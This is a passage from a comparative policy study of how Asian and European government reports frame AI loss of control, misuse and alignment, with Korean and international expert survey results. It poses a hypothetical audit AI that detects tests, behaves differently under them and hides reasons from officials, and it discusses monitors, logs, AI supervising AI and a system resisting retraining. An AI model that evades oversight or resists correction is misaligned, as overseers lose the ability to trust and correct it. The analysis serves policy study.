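By 2023 the government was worried about other risks. A presentation by 総務省, the communications ministry, reproduces seven that the government's AI Strategy Council listed that May: leaks of confidential or personal data, easier crime, disinformation, more sophisticated cyberattacks, the use of AI in schools, copyright infringement and unemployment. Loss of control isn't among them. The council wanted to promote AI while putting up "guardrails" (飯野, *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, 2024). A year later the communications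 and economy ministries updated three earlier sets of guidelines, including those of 2017, and combined them into one set for businesses that develop, provide or use AI (総務省・経済産業省, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要*, 2024). The controllability principle therefore has an official successor, though mostly different risks prompted the merger of the guidelines.

Superintelligence largely dropped out of the early reports within two months, local failures and reward hacking took its place, and by 2023 the list of urgent problems included neither. The list's purpose surely explains part of this change. The council wrote it six months after the release of ChatGPT, when most people used AI to produce text and pictures, and a list about AI agents might have looked quite different. It is also more than three years old, and Japan has since adopted an AI law and an AI Basic Plan, so the list isn't enough to judge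 how seriously the government, or a research adviser such as JST-CRDS, takes loss of control today.

### Five meanings of control

The Japanese authors mostly had engineering in mind when they wrote about control. Barichella (2026) uses the word much more broadly in *Révolution des technologies de l'intelligence artificielle à l'horizon 2035*, a French study from June 2026 on how people can keep control of AI. The Institut Jacques Delors, a think tank, published the study, and a club of managers who run companies' computer systems commissioned it, so it is not a government report. It draws on about a dozen interviews and 460 survey responses, 423 from the institute's own network and 37 from the club, so the results reflect opinion in these circles and can't be generalized to all Europeans.

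The cover is about how to "garder le contrôle" (keep control), but the summary's heading is about how to "reprendre le contrôle" (take back control). There are at least five kinds of control, and whether Europe still has control to keep depends on which kind is meant.

| Meaning | Short passage | Who loses control |
|---|---|---|
| Being able to stop or correct a system | "停止、ネットワークからの切断、修理" (stopping, disconnection from the network, repair), ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 | Its operators |
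| A person's part in each decision | "contrôle humain pour l'évaluation RH" (human control of staff assessments), Barichella | The person who should decide |
| Public authority over the technology | "una IA desgobernada" (an ungoverned AI), Pedro Sánchez | The state |
| Independence from foreign suppliers | "65 % contrôlé par AWS, Azure, Google Cloud" (65% controlled by these companies), Barichella | The country |
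| A system that escapes all control | "人類が […] 制御を喪失するリスク" (the risk that humanity loses control), ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 | Everyone |

Engineers can test whether a system can be stopped or corrected. Barichella calls for "kill switches" that turn a system off instantly, because engineers working on the next generation of AI have reported worrying behaviour, including disobeying instructions. He also wants quick ways to report such incidents to developers. An international technical specification, ISO/IEC (2024), now covers the controllability of automated AI systems.

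Procedures determine a person's part in each decision. A 2024 EU directive restricts how digital platforms may use algorithms to manage their workers, and Barichella would extend these restrictions to all the employees concerned. Managers would then have to examine an AI's assessments of their staff. But the French *contrôle* can also mean a check, and a manager may check every assessment without being able to change or switch off the system that produced it. International talks on autonomous weapons are also largely about control in this second sense, a person's part in each decision.

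Control as public authority concerns who makes the rules. The ungoverned AI that worries Spain's prime minister might obey its owners perfectly, and his complaint would be that they, rather than public authorities, control it. The Austrian parliament's note combined this meaning with a more personal one when it warned that "individual and political control" might become impossible.

Independence here means relying less on foreign suppliers. According to Barichella, three American companies control 65% of Europe's cloud computing, the rented servers on which most AI runs, and 65% of organisations in the EU say they can't stay competitive without some non-European suppliers. He wants the EU and its members to raise at least €300 billion more by 2035 to reduce this dependence. He also argues that an American law that reaches data held abroad already overrides European data protection. These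 problems would be just as serious if every AI system did exactly what its users asked.

The fifth meaning is the only one in which nobody has control. In the third and fourth, control has passed to someone else, such as a company or a foreign state, and the usual remedies are political ones such as laws, taxes, subsidies and negotiation. Those remedies work only if someone can make the system obey. In the fifth, a government has no such person or organisation to fine or negotiate with.

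### A switch nobody can afford to use

Suppose an AI system runs a country's payments, and its operators begin to suspect a fault. They know its off switch works. But the staff who once processed payments have left, and turning the system off would stop wages and shop purchases for weeks.

Some arithmetic shows how much the switch is worth. Say the fault, if it is real, would do €50 billion of damage, that a shutdown would prevent all of it, and that the shutdown itself would cost €10 billion. A shutdown is worthwhile only if the probability of the fault exceeds

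10 ÷ 50 = 0.2

Operators who see a 15% chance of disaster would therefore leave the system running, and on these numbers they would be right. If a backup system cut the cost of a shutdown to €1 billion, the threshold would fall to 2%, and the same operators would press the switch. The backup system would give them much more control without any change to the switch itself.

On a narrow view of the first meaning, they had control all along, because the system stops when told to. Japan's 2017 guidelines support a stricter view. They ask developers to consider whether stopping a system would be *effective* (実効性), and a stop that nobody dares to use isn't very effective. Under the 2016 definition, control counts as lost once it becomes difficult, so they would have lost control of the payment system.

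The second meaning doesn't settle the case, because an official might approve every large payment and still be unable to do without the system. Public authority is also weaker than it looks. Parliament can pass a law allowing the regulator to shut the system down, but the company that runs it knows the regulator won't, and can bargain accordingly. The effect on national independence depends on who owns the company. If the owner is foreign, another government might be able to use the threat of a shutdown as leverage. Domestic ownership largely removes this danger, although a shutdown would do just as much damage.

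This case only partly fits the English-language sense of loss of control. The system isn't evading anyone, so this is not what Bengio and colleagues call active loss of control, but it is close to the passive kind and to the irreversible dependence that the British science office described. Although the system still follows instructions, it meets half of the International AI Safety Report's description because regaining control would be "extremely costly".

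The remedy is to make shutdowns less disruptive, since a better off switch would achieve nothing. A country could keep a second system from another supplier, limit the share of payments that any one system handles, and rehearse doing the work by hand. In 2016 the Japanese panel rightly recommended preparing to manage by hand if the network that guides self-driving cars broke down, and its courses for out-of-practice drivers serve the same purpose. Such measures are expensive and look wasteful in years when nothing goes wrong, which is probably why organisations neglect them.

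### A lawful system that hides what it does

The second system chooses which tax returns to audit. A company in the same country built it and runs it on domestic servers. The system passes the tests and produces the records that the law requires, and an official approves each audit. But it detects when it is being tested and behaves differently, and it omits some of its reasons from the explanations it gives the official.

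Anyone who understands control as national independence would find nothing wrong here, since no foreign company or government is involved. Public authority also looks intact, because the law applies and the company obeys it. But the regulator can enforce the law only on the basis of what the system shows it. Similarly, the official who approves each audit takes part in every decision but relies on an edited account.

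The off switch works in this case as well, and using it would cause little disruption, but nobody has a reason to press it. Operators can correct the mistakes they know about, but they control the hidden behaviour only in principle. In the payments case, they had a reason to act, but the disruption would have been too great.

Under the English-language definition, the operators have not yet lost control, because they could recover it on the day they discovered the deception. But Bengio and colleagues consider the ability to evade oversight one of the capabilities necessary for a loss of control. If systems were more capable and had wider access, the operators might discover the deception too late. The tax system is therefore a more worrying sign of what could follow than a collapse of payments, even though it does far less damage.

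The Japanese texts offer several remedies, and the case shows which would help. The guidelines recommend testing a system in a closed environment before release, but a system that can recognise a test will probably pass. The robot scenarios recommend logs, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. Logs help much more if a separate program writes them where the AI can't alter them than if the AI describes its own actions. Supervision by another AI could catch things that a busy official would miss, but it could also fail in the same way as the system it watches, particularly if both come from the same underlying model. This remedy therefore depends heavily on the supervising AI being "trustworthy", as the guidelines put it.

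The panel's category of opacity comes closest to this problem but isn't quite the same. In the robot scenarios, people can't see why a machine acted because its interface is poor or because too many systems interact. Better records would largely solve that. If a system hides things, however, auditors have to assume that the records may mislead them. They need tests that look like ordinary work, independent checks of the results and, where possible, inspection of the model's internals. Until those checks succeed, it is sensible to limit the system's access.

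Remedies for one kind of lost control can make another worse. Barichella describes how the EU supports European champions such as the French company Mistral to reduce its dependence on American technology. Switching off any one supplier would be less disruptive if several European companies competed for public contracts. A country that relied on a single national champion to run payments, taxes and hospitals would gain independence, but no minister would dare to switch that company's systems off.

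## Misuse: which harmful uses the reports count

Misuse is a more familiar danger than loss of control. Every country in this comparison already punishes fraud, sabotage and murder, and officials can worry about criminals using chatbots without first deciding whether machines will ever match human abilities. Reports in the five languages ought therefore to agree more easily on misuse than on any other danger.

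The reports largely agree about fake videos, disinformation and hacking. They agree much less consistently about weapons that could kill large numbers of people, though this seems to depend more on what each report was meant to study than on the language it was written in.

### Korea's borrowed categories

The fullest list comes from South Korea, where 노, 유 and colleagues (2024) classified AI risks for the software policy institute SPRi in *AI 위험 유형 및 사례 분석* ("Types of AI risk and case analysis"). They complained that governments, companies and universities each had their own list of risks but no common one, so they compared four: the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report from May 2024, a profile of generative AI by the American standards agency NIST, a review of 43 earlier papers and reports by researchers at MIT, and a study of laws and company policies by Yi Zeng and colleagues.

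The Korean report judges the interim report the most comprehensive and adopts its four headings. Three of these remain in the 2026 edition. The fourth, "cross-cutting risk factors", covers conditions that make the other risks worse, such as slow regulation, and the Korean report concedes that this heading differs somewhat in kind from the other three.

Malicious use (악의적 사용) covers disinformation, cyberattacks, harm to individuals through fake content, and scientific knowledge that could help someone make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also includes, from the other lists, violent, hateful or sexual content and dishonest uses such as plagiarism. The category groups uses by intention, so a government can't use it to judge how serious they are, since plagiarism and help with nuclear weapons both fall under it.

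For each risk, 노 and colleagues marked whether each of the four lists covers it mostly, partly or not at all. They marked only two of the seven kinds of malicious use, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, as mostly covered by every list. They marked loss of control as mostly covered only by the interim report and not covered at all by NIST's profile. These marks are their own judgements, but they suggest that the specialist literature agreed about mass-casualty misuse at least as much as about fake videos.

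The paper's examples of misuse don't all fit the category equally well. Criminals used a tool called WormGPT to write convincing phishing emails. In January 2024, automated calls imitating President Biden's voice discouraged thousands of people in New Hampshire from voting, and the American communications regulator fined the consultant behind them. Fake pictures of the war between Israel and Hamas spread on social media. The cyberattack example fits less well because it relies partly on a finding that 62% of the code GPT-4 wrote misused programming interfaces. A programmer who trusts faulty code intends no harm, so the paper's scheme would class this as a malfunction. The paper also cites evidence that AI agents could hack websites without human help, which does fit the misuse category.

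The biological example is hypothetical: people could use language models to create dangerous pathogens or quickly produce targeted biological weapons. The report cites an article by Jonas Sandbrink whose title distinguishes the risks of language models from those of biological design tools, which are specialised programs for scientists, but it attributes the whole danger to language models. The distinction matters for policy because a filter on a chatbot doesn't restrict a separate design program. The report does mention one practical response, a benchmark that measures what models know about dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking so that developers can remove that knowledge.

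SPRi lists military AI under loss of control. In simulated war games, generative AI made decisions that its users found hard to predict, and on rare occasions it deployed nuclear weapons. That example fits the category reasonably well, but the same entry includes Israel's Lavender and the American Project Maven, which armies use to find or strike targets. An army that gets the targets it wanted hasn't lost control, and its government won't call this misuse either. The four kinds of malicious use in the 2026 International AI Safety Report don't include such military uses. Autonomous weapons may be among the most dangerous uses of AI, yet they have no obvious place in the English-language scheme that SPRi borrowed.

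노 and colleagues conclude that malicious use currently accounts for the largest number of harmful incidents and needs clear penalties and liability rules. They note that most offenders need little technical skill because they exploit functions anyone can use. Detection software helps only until someone finds a way round it, so the paper also discusses "prebunking", or warning people about manipulation before they encounter it, which Google tried before an election in Indonesia. Prebunking is a sensible defence against fake videos, which work only if people believe them, but it would not protect people from a pathogen.

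The report is weak evidence of official Korean opinion because it carries a notice that the views are the researchers' own and may differ from the science ministry's. When they wrote it, legislators were still debating several AI bills, some mainly to regulate AI and others to promote the industry. The resulting AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, does both. It requires companies to label realistic AI-generated content, which directly addresses deepfakes (fake recordings or pictures of real people or events). Developers who train systems with very large amounts of computing power must also identify, assess and reduce the risks. That duty is broad enough to cover the risk of a system helping someone with weapons, but it applies to the developer rather than the person who misuses the system.

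### What people already do with AI

France's parliamentary office borrowed its categories too. In the 2024 Sénat report, the rapporteurs reproduce a typology from a Google study of how people misuse generative AI, which the Korean authors also list among their references. It has ten tactics in three groups:

- imitating people, through impersonation, use of their likeness, fake accounts, sexual images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material;
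- faking or copying things, through forged evidence, breaches of intellectual property and counterfeit works;
- using the output to automate an operation or tailor it to particular victims.

The rapporteurs call this typology "précise et assez complète" (precise and fairly complete). It describes petty crime and propaganda well, but none of its ten tactics involves a weapon. Google's researchers based it on real incidents, so it can't include disasters that nobody has caused yet.

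The rapporteurs write that they don't aim to cover every risk of AI and will concentrate on the cybersecurity of generative AI and the debate about existential risk. This selection is curious because it includes both fake accounts and human extinction, and an attack with an engineered virus would fall somewhere between them in severity.

"Cybersecurity" also covers two problems here, attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems. On the first, the rapporteurs note that Codestral, a model from the French company Mistral, handles more than 80 programming languages and that users can get round companies' safeguards. Most of the detail in the Sénat report is about attacks on AI systems and comes from a guide by the cybersecurity agency ANSSI. An intruder might extract confidential data from a model, use it to reach a company's internal messages, or steal its parameters. In English-language terms,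 most of this is a security problem, though a thief could go on to misuse a stolen model.

Germany's report is narrower because the Bundestag's digital committee proposed a short study of deepfakes, which the research committee ordered from TAB. Madeira and Albrecht (2025) therefore had no reason to discuss biological weapons in *Rechtliche und gesellschaftliche Herausforderungen und Potenziale von Deepfakes* ("Legal and social challenges and potential of deepfakes"), but they go further on deepfakes than the French or Korean reports. They describe how a caller with a cloned voice persuaded a manager at a British energy company in 2019 to transfer €220,000 to a Hungarian account, and they warn that deepfakes can also defeat the identity checks used in online banking.

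Madeira and Albrecht's most disturbing example is MrDeepFakes, a website with about 650,000 users that offered nearly 70,000 sexual videos and pictures of people who hadn't consented. German police investigated a case involving a federal minister but, according to a media report, couldn't identify the operators. Journalists traced a suspected administrator to Canada, and the site closed in May 2025, shortly after they asked that person for comment. Madeira and Albrecht find gaps in German law, especially on sexual deepfakes of adults, but the example suggests that a better law would achieve little if nobody could find the offender. The English summary of *Deepfakes* on TAB's website lists sexual violence first, followed by financial fraud and attempts to influence politics. A 2024 Swiss study, *Deepfakes und manipulierte Realitäten*, finds that some political deepfakes and fraud cases appear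 to confirm earlier worries, but that useful applications have also appeared.

The French and German reports differ on the political effects of disinformation. The French rapporteurs fear that it could destabilise whole countries or particular military operations. They note that the World Economic Forum's 2024 report ranks it as the greatest short-term global risk, and that some fakes of American election candidates had tens of millions of views. In the German report, Madeira and Albrecht found only a few studies of the effect on public opinion. These leave it "unklar bis zweifelhaft" (unclear to doubtful) whether the fakes achieved much, mainly because they were of poor quality and hardly spread.

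The German assessment is better supported on whether fakes change votes. View counts don't show whether a fake changed anyone's vote, and the forum's ranking is based on what experts fear. The French rapporteurs also cite an analysis of 136,000 fact-checks in which AI fakes multiplied from the spring of 2023, but this reflects what fact-checkers were examining and doesn't show what voters came to believe. Still, Madeira and Albrecht recognise that people who know any recording might be fake may gradually stop trusting genuine ones. A study of one election would probably miss that.

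### Weapons in Spain, a single word in Japan

In the summary of *HispanIA 2040*, the Oficina Nacional de Prospectiva y Estrategia presents AI mostly as a help to the security services, which could use it to anticipate cyber threats, identify patterns of crime, reduce reoffending in cases of gender violence and improve the response to terrorist attacks. But the office also wants Spain to strengthen its defences against cyberattacks and promote an international agreement to guarantee "el control humano sobre los sistemas de armas autónomos" (human control over autonomous weapon systems), the subject of UN talks in Geneva.

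The office has doubts about human-level AI, but it takes the risk of mass killing with AI seriously and warns that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons. The treaty would cover only autonomous weapons, however, and the closest the office comes to addressing biological weapons is the general auditing of AI models.

Japan's communications ministry (総務省) includes a table of about twenty AI risks in its annual white paper on information and communications, *令和7年版 情報通信白書* (2025). The table, reproduced from the government's guidelines for AI businesses, lists misuse (悪用) with no detail about who might misuse AI or for what. Other entries that overlap with misuse are false information, harm to democracy, financial losses, and attacks on AI systems such as poisoning their data. The table divides risks into technical ones, which are mainly peculiar to AI systems, and social ones, which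 already exist and which AI reproduces or amplifies.

The ministry warns that the table is only an example and isn't exhaustive. It also worries that Japan lags behind the leading countries in AI. The white paper cites a Stanford ranking that put Japan ninth in 2023, and calls for more development and use of AI alongside risk management. A firm deciding whether to buy a chatbot has little use for an entry on bioterrorism, so the short list is weak evidence that Japanese officials dismiss the danger.

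### How far the agreement goes

The table compares the main passages on harmful use. For Spain, these are the foreword, the summary and the warning about biological weapons. A dash means that these passages don't mention a subject, though the report may mention it elsewhere.

| Harmful use | Korea: 노 and colleagues | France: Sénat | Germany: Madeira and Albrecht | Spain: Oficina Nacional de Prospectiva y Estrategia | Japan: 総務省 |
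|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deepfakes | Analysed | Analysed | Analysed | – | Mentioned only as "misuse" and financial loss |
| Political manipulation | Analysed | Analysed | Analysed | Mentioned as a general threat to democracy | Mentioned |
| Cyberattack | Analysed | Analysed, mostly as attacks on AI | Mentioned, as defeating identity checks | Mentioned, with proposals | Mentioned, as attacks on AI |
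| Biological and chemical weapons | Analysed briefly | – | – (outside the commission) | Mentioned (biological) | – |
| Autonomous weapons | Mentioned, under loss of control | – | – (outside the commission) | Mentioned, with a proposed treaty | – |

Political manipulation and cyberattack have an entry in every column, while each kind of weapon appears in only two. In these passages, the reports therefore agree less about mass-casualty harm than about manipulation and cyberattack. They still agree more about misuse than about human-level AI or existential risk, since none of them disputes that people misuse AI.

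Some of the agreement between the French and Korean lists of tactics comes from their use of the same Google study, so they shouldn't count as two independent judgements. The dashes also don't show that a language barrier kept an idea from spreading. 노 and colleagues describe weapons of mass destruction in Korean, the French state tests models for knowledge of such weapons, and TAB has a separate project on biological weapons. A reader who looked only at the deepfake study would wrongly conclude that the German parliament's advisers were ignoring them.

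The preference for incidents may do more to keep weapons out. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals use AI to commit 50,000 frauds a year at an average cost of €10,000, which makes €500 million. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that someone uses AI to start an epidemic costing €1 trillion. The expected cost of the epidemic is

€1,000,000,000,000 × 0.001 = €1 billion a year

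or twice that of the frauds. Yet after ten years an office that counts incidents would have half a million frauds on file and, with a probability of about 99%, no epidemics. A sceptic could put the annual chance at one in 100,000, which would cut the expected cost to €10 million and make fraud by far the bigger problem. Counting more frauds won't settle which of them is right. That takes research into what models can do and what else an attacker would need, such as materials, a laboratory and practical skill.

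Even where every report has an entry, the entries may not cover the same acts. Madeira and Albrecht describe Chinese rules from 2023 that forbid the misuse of synthetic media, including content that damages the country's reputation, with no exception for art or free expression. A Berlin court banned a video by an artists' group in which Chancellor Olaf Scholz appeared to call for a ban on the far-right party AfD, partly because viewers might not recognise it as satire. German police may generate artificial child abuse images to infiltrate criminal networks, although others who make such images commit a crime. What counts as misuse therefore depends on who is acting and who makes the rules, so if two governments promise to fight it, one might mean fraud and the other criticism of the government.

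### Do the security services already have it in hand?

Defence ministries and intelligence agencies may be studying the worst forms of misuse in secret, in which case published reports understate what governments know. France and Korea show some signs of this. France's defence and security secretariat helps to lead INESIA, the institute that tests models, and the public learns little beyond the subjects of its work. Korea's AI Basic Act exempts systems developed and used only for defence or national security. Governments also have a good reason for discretion, because a detailed account of where a model helps to make a pathogen could guide an attacker.

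Secrecy is a much better explanation for a report leaving out details than for it leaving out a whole subject. A government can say that AI might help terrorists make biological weapons without revealing how, as the Spanish office did in a study with a foreword by the prime minister. Governments also publicly discuss autonomous weapons, which are just as much a matter for defence ministries.

The explanation is also hard to test, because a country with a secret programme may publish as little as a country with none. A government could remove some of the doubt by naming the body responsible, its budget and the kinds of model it has tested. France has done part of this with INESIA. Parliaments need at least this information, because legislators can't sensibly decide whether to make companies test for these dangers without knowing whether anyone already does. TAB's project on biological weapons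 should show how much a parliamentary office can discuss publicly.

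## Alignment and the safety practices experts support

Governments that want "aligned" AI may want different systems, just as governments that promise to fight misuse may have different acts in mind, because the word has at least three meanings. An aligned system can be one that does what its developer or user intends, one that acts on human values even without instructions, or one that obeys the law and respects human rights. The definition by Bengio and colleagues can cover all three because it refers to intentions, values and norms.

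Each meaning of alignment creates work for different people. Engineers can test the first by comparing what a system did with what somebody asked it to do. Before anyone can test the second, someone has to decide whose values count. The third is a matter for legislators and courts, and the right answer depends on the country.

### The word in five languages

*ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024), the eight-page summary of the French parliamentary report, uses *alignement* in two ways. The first is a step in training. Developers design a model's architecture, train it on large amounts of data, and then fine-tune it with supervised learning and "une phase d'alignement" (an alignment phase). The second is the ethical question of how to guarantee that AI "s'aligne sur nos valeurs" (aligns with our values) and respects human rights and humanist principles.

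The rapporteurs answer the ethical question with shared good practice, regulation, technological sovereignty and, above all, education. Apart from regulation, these political remedies would have little direct effect on the training step. Even if that step goes as planned, the model could still have values the rapporteurs dislike, because the company decides what to align it with.

It is also unclear whether "our values" are humanity's, Europe's or France's, and the French don't agree among themselves. The rapporteurs fear that English-speaking companies will spread American culture through AI, and they want models that reflect French culture. They also mention complaints about "woke" AI. Human rights are a firmer standard, since governments have at least signed lists of them.

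The full Sénat report also uses "alignement" in a sense unrelated to safety when it describes IBM's six "modèles d'alignement", which dominated machine translation in the 1990s and 2000s. A count of the word as a measure of French interest in AI safety would include these uses too.

Japanese writers can borrow the English word "alignment" as アライメント (*araimento*). *AIリスク対策技術* ("Technology for dealing with AI risks"), by the research adviser JST-CRDS (2026), lists it as a keyword beside "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check. The paper's table of risks has a row for unexpected behaviour and uncontrollability with two entries, "不適切な副目標生成" (the generation of unsuitable subgoals) and superintelligence. A subgoal is unsuitable when it departs from what people wanted, so the first entry is close to the first meaning of alignment and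 to von Wendt's worry about instrumental goals. Social bias and damage to democracy have a separate row.

The government's 2023 list of urgent risks did not include superintelligence or loss of control. Both reappear in the 2026 table, but that table is part of a survey of research fields, which also has forty pages on software quality, fake content and many other topics.

The Korean word for alignment is 정렬 (*jeongnyeol*), which ordinarily means lining things up and which programmers also use for sorting data. *AI 안전의 개념과 범위* ("The concept and scope of AI safety"; 유, 노 and 조, 2024), a paper by SPRi and Korea's AI Safety Institute, does not list the word in its glossary, but it covers the three meanings of alignment under other names. The glossary, which relies mostly on international standards, defines reliability as "consistent intended behaviour and results", which is roughly the first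 meaning. AI ethics covers moral values, social norms and basic rights, and AI law covers legal duties. The paper places all of these under trustworthiness, its broadest term.

A Korean official could therefore discuss every kind of alignment without using the word. The glossary may have no entry for alignment simply because it depends on standards documents. A lack of interest in the more extreme dangers isn't the reason, since the paper also calls for early research into whether AI agents could replicate themselves and whether people could control them.

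German writers can choose between *Ausrichtung* and the English word, and Spanish writers between *alineación* and *alineamiento*. In both languages, discussions of the idea are easier to find than definitions. Von Wendt's comparison with a client who can't get a builder to follow the plans illustrates the first meaning. In its note, the Austrian parliament asks which goals AI systems will pursue, but not whose goals those should be. Spain's foresight office wants auditors to check models for fairness and respect for fundamental rights, which is mostly the third meaning. Its list has no separate check on whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended.

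### A harmful request within the law

Suppose an online casino asks an AI system to find customers who are struggling to stop gambling and send each of them an offer at the hour they are most likely to give in. This is legal where the casino operates.

Under the first meaning, a system that complies is aligned with its user, but it is aligned with its developer only if the developer allows such uses. Under the second, most people would probably find the request cruel and expect the system to refuse. Others would defend an adult's freedom to gamble, and there is no agreed way to weigh that freedom against the harm. Under the third, the system has broken no law. A lawyer might argue that the state has failed to protect the customers' rights, but that argument concerns the state's duties and gives the system little guidance.

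In the opposite case, a law violates human rights, so an AI system can't follow both. For example, a user in a country that bans synthetic media damaging to its reputation might ask for a harmless satirical video of a minister. A system that follows the user's wishes would make the video, as would one that protects free expression and probably one that acts on widely shared values. A system that obeys local law would refuse.

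These cases matter for catastrophic risk because reducing the risk of misuse can increase the risk of losing control, and vice versa. A system that obeys every user is easy to stop, but it will also help terrorists. A system that puts its values above its instructions may refuse to help them, but if its values are wrong or it applies them badly, it might also resist an engineer who wants to retrain it. A government that wants AI to follow both instructions and values has to say which takes priority and when. It could reasonably want a system that refuses some tasks but never resists being stopped or corrected, but the phrase *nos valeurs* ("our values") is too vague to specify that.

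### What Korean experts fear

Experts may differ less than the reports do, since each report was written for a different client. The best evidence comes from ETRI, the Korean public laboratory. 정 (2024) surveyed 96 Korean experts in *AGI 안전 및 거버넌스 관행(practice)에 관한 국내외 전문가 인식 비교* ("Comparison of Korean and foreign experts' perceptions of AGI safety and governance practices"). According to the report, its views are the researcher's and not ETRI's official position.

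In one question, the experts chose the greatest threat to human survival from a list of five. Climate change received 49 votes, nuclear war 26, AGI 10, a pandemic 6 and an asteroid 5. Because each expert could choose only one threat, the votes don't establish that the experts think little of the danger from AGI. Someone who put the risk from climate change at 6% and the risk from AGI at 5% would give the same answer as someone who chose climate change and thought AGI harmless.

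On a seven-point scale weighing AGI's benefits against its risks, 46 of the experts (47.9%) leaned towards the benefits, 27 (28.1%) leaned towards the risks, and 23 thought them equal. At the ends of the scale, 16 saw large potential benefits and 7 saw large potential risks.

The experts could then choose up to three reasons why AGI is dangerous. Loss of control came first with 20.7%, ahead of disinformation and the manipulation of opinion (13.5%), dual use (11.7%), and harm to individuals from fake content and cyberattacks (10.9% each). Effects on the labour market got 5.6%. If these are shares of all choices, and every expert made between one and three, then between 20 and 60 of the 96 experts picked loss of control.

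That order differs from the one in most government reports, which give more space to fakes and fraud, but the ETRI question was about a technology that did not yet exist.

### Fifty practices

정 had no foreign answers to those three questions. The comparison with other countries uses a fourth part, which repeats an English-language survey of what AI companies should do.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of the 92 people invited, 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Respondents rated 50 statements about "AGI labs" (companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic) from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Thirty statements required an answer and 20 were optional.

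The surveyed experts agreed with nearly every statement. The average rating was 1.39, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed disagreement. About 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, restrict its use, and pay outsiders to attack it in search of weaknesses (red teaming). Experts disagreed most with the statement that companies should not release models much more capable than any existing ones, but only 16.2% disagreed with it.

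Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement. It is easier to agree that companies should audit their models than to agree on who should audit them, when, and what happens if a model fails. The statements also gave no dates, so one respondent may have been thinking of the following year and another of the last months before AGI.

The Korean experts were less enthusiastic, with an average of about 1.03 across the 50 practices. They rated 42 practices lower than the foreign experts did, two the same and six higher. But 48 of their 50 averages were still positive, though only barely for notifying other companies before a release (0.01). The table shows some of the largest differences, followed by some of the smallest and two practices the Koreans rated higher.

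| Practice | Korean experts | Foreign experts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a significant share of staff work on safety and alignment rather than capabilities | 0.33 | 1.69 | −1.36 |
| Increase the scale of the largest training runs only gradually | −0.17 | 1.16 | −1.33 |
| Don't release models much more capable than existing ones | −0.69 | 0.64 | −1.33 |
| Consider offering powerful models only through an online interface | 0.20 | 1.19 | −0.99 |
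| Commission outside audits before release | 0.91 | 1.80 | −0.89 |
| Publish a strategy for safety and alignment | 0.86 | 1.50 | −0.64 |
| Use the latest safety and alignment techniques | 1.63 | 1.75 | −0.12 |
| Require two people for critical decisions | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0 |
| Have an independent internal audit team | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0 |
| Avoid hype | 1.31 | 1.18 | +0.13 |
| Manage risk across the whole organisation | 1.22 | 1.00 | +0.22 |

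Three of these statements mention alignment, and Korean support for them varies widely. Using the latest alignment techniques ranks third of all 50 practices among the Koreans, with a score of 1.63, behind testing for dangerous capabilities (1.66) and assessing risks before release (1.64). ETRI's top-five list gives third place and the 1.63 score to monitoring, but this is probably a mistake, because the full table gives monitoring 1.47. Support falls by about half when companies would have to publish their alignment strategy, and most of it disappears when they would have to move staff away from making models more capable.

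The rest of the table has a similar pattern. The two groups nearly agree on how a company should manage itself, with average gaps of 0.11 for risk management and 0.20 for information security. They differ more on outside scrutiny (0.45) and most on development (0.64), a category that includes limits on how fast companies build.

South Korea's wish to catch up with the leading AI countries might explain some of this, since a company that is behind has more to lose from a rule that it may only scale up gradually. But it doesn't explain why the practice the Koreans liked least was a ban on releasing models far ahead of all existing ones. Such a ban would restrain the leader and leave followers free to close the gap, so a country in second or third place should welcome it. Perhaps respondents thought it would slow progress in general, or doubted that any leader would comply.

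### Comparing like with like

The two surveys recruited different kinds of people. Schuett and colleagues looked for experts with a record in AGI safety and governance, choosing organisations first and then individuals within them. They acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew. The 33 respondents who agreed to be named worked mostly at American and British institutions. "Foreign experts" in the Korean title therefore means roughly the English-speaking AI safety community in the spring of 2023, rather than experts in France, Germany, Spain or Japan.

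ETRI's respondents were either AI developers in companies, institutes and universities or researchers on law and institutions. 정 found a clear difference between these groups, with developers averaging 0.83 and the legal researchers 1.23. Among the foreign experts, staff of AI companies were the most supportive at 1.54, followed by civil society at 1.36 and academics at 1.16.

The Korean legal researchers agreed with the practices slightly more than the foreign academics did. Most of the national gap comes from the people who build AI, and the samples of these people are the hardest to compare. The Google DeepMind employees whom Schuett and colleagues invited for their expertise in AI safety are unlikely to share the views of a typical engineer there. If ETRI had surveyed ordinary developers in California, they might have been as reluctant as those in Korea. On this evidence, a person's job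 could affect their support for the practices more than their nationality does.

The way people used the scale matters too. Both surveys left "don't know" out of the averages but counted a neutral answer as zero. Suppose that 20 of 100 experts have no opinion on a practice, and that the other 80 give it an average of 1.5. If the 20 choose "don't know", the average remains 1.5. If they choose the neutral answer, it falls to

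(80 × 1.5 + 20 × 0) ÷ 100 = 1.2

The Korean experts seem to have preferred the neutral answer. Their highest rates of "don't know" were mostly between 3% and 6%, while a quarter of the foreign experts answered "don't know" on organisation-wide risk management. This preference may explain some of the smaller gaps, but it can't explain the two negative Korean averages, because neutral answers move an average towards zero and can't move it below zero.

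Translation changed some of the statements. The English statement was that companies should test for dangerous capabilities, with manipulation and power-seeking as examples. The Korean version is that they should evaluate their models' "위해 가능성" (potential for harm), with no examples. Respondents could fully agree with the Korean version even if they had never heard of power-seeking AI or thought the idea absurd. This practice received the highest Korean rating, but the rating is weaker evidence of a shared view than it seems.

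The English statement on gradual scaling limits only the growth of computing power, but the Korean translation is stricter and also limits the growth of data. In the statement with the largest gap, "a significant fraction" of employees became "상당 부분" (a considerable part), which some readers may have taken to mean a larger share. Neither change seems big enough to produce a gap of 1.3 points, but both would lower Korean support.

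The Korean version of the statement on organisation-wide risk management was probably better than the English one, which named two technical frameworks that Schuett and colleagues later suspected many respondents did not know. The Korean version describes the idea in plain words. Korean support exceeds foreign support by more on this practice than on any other.

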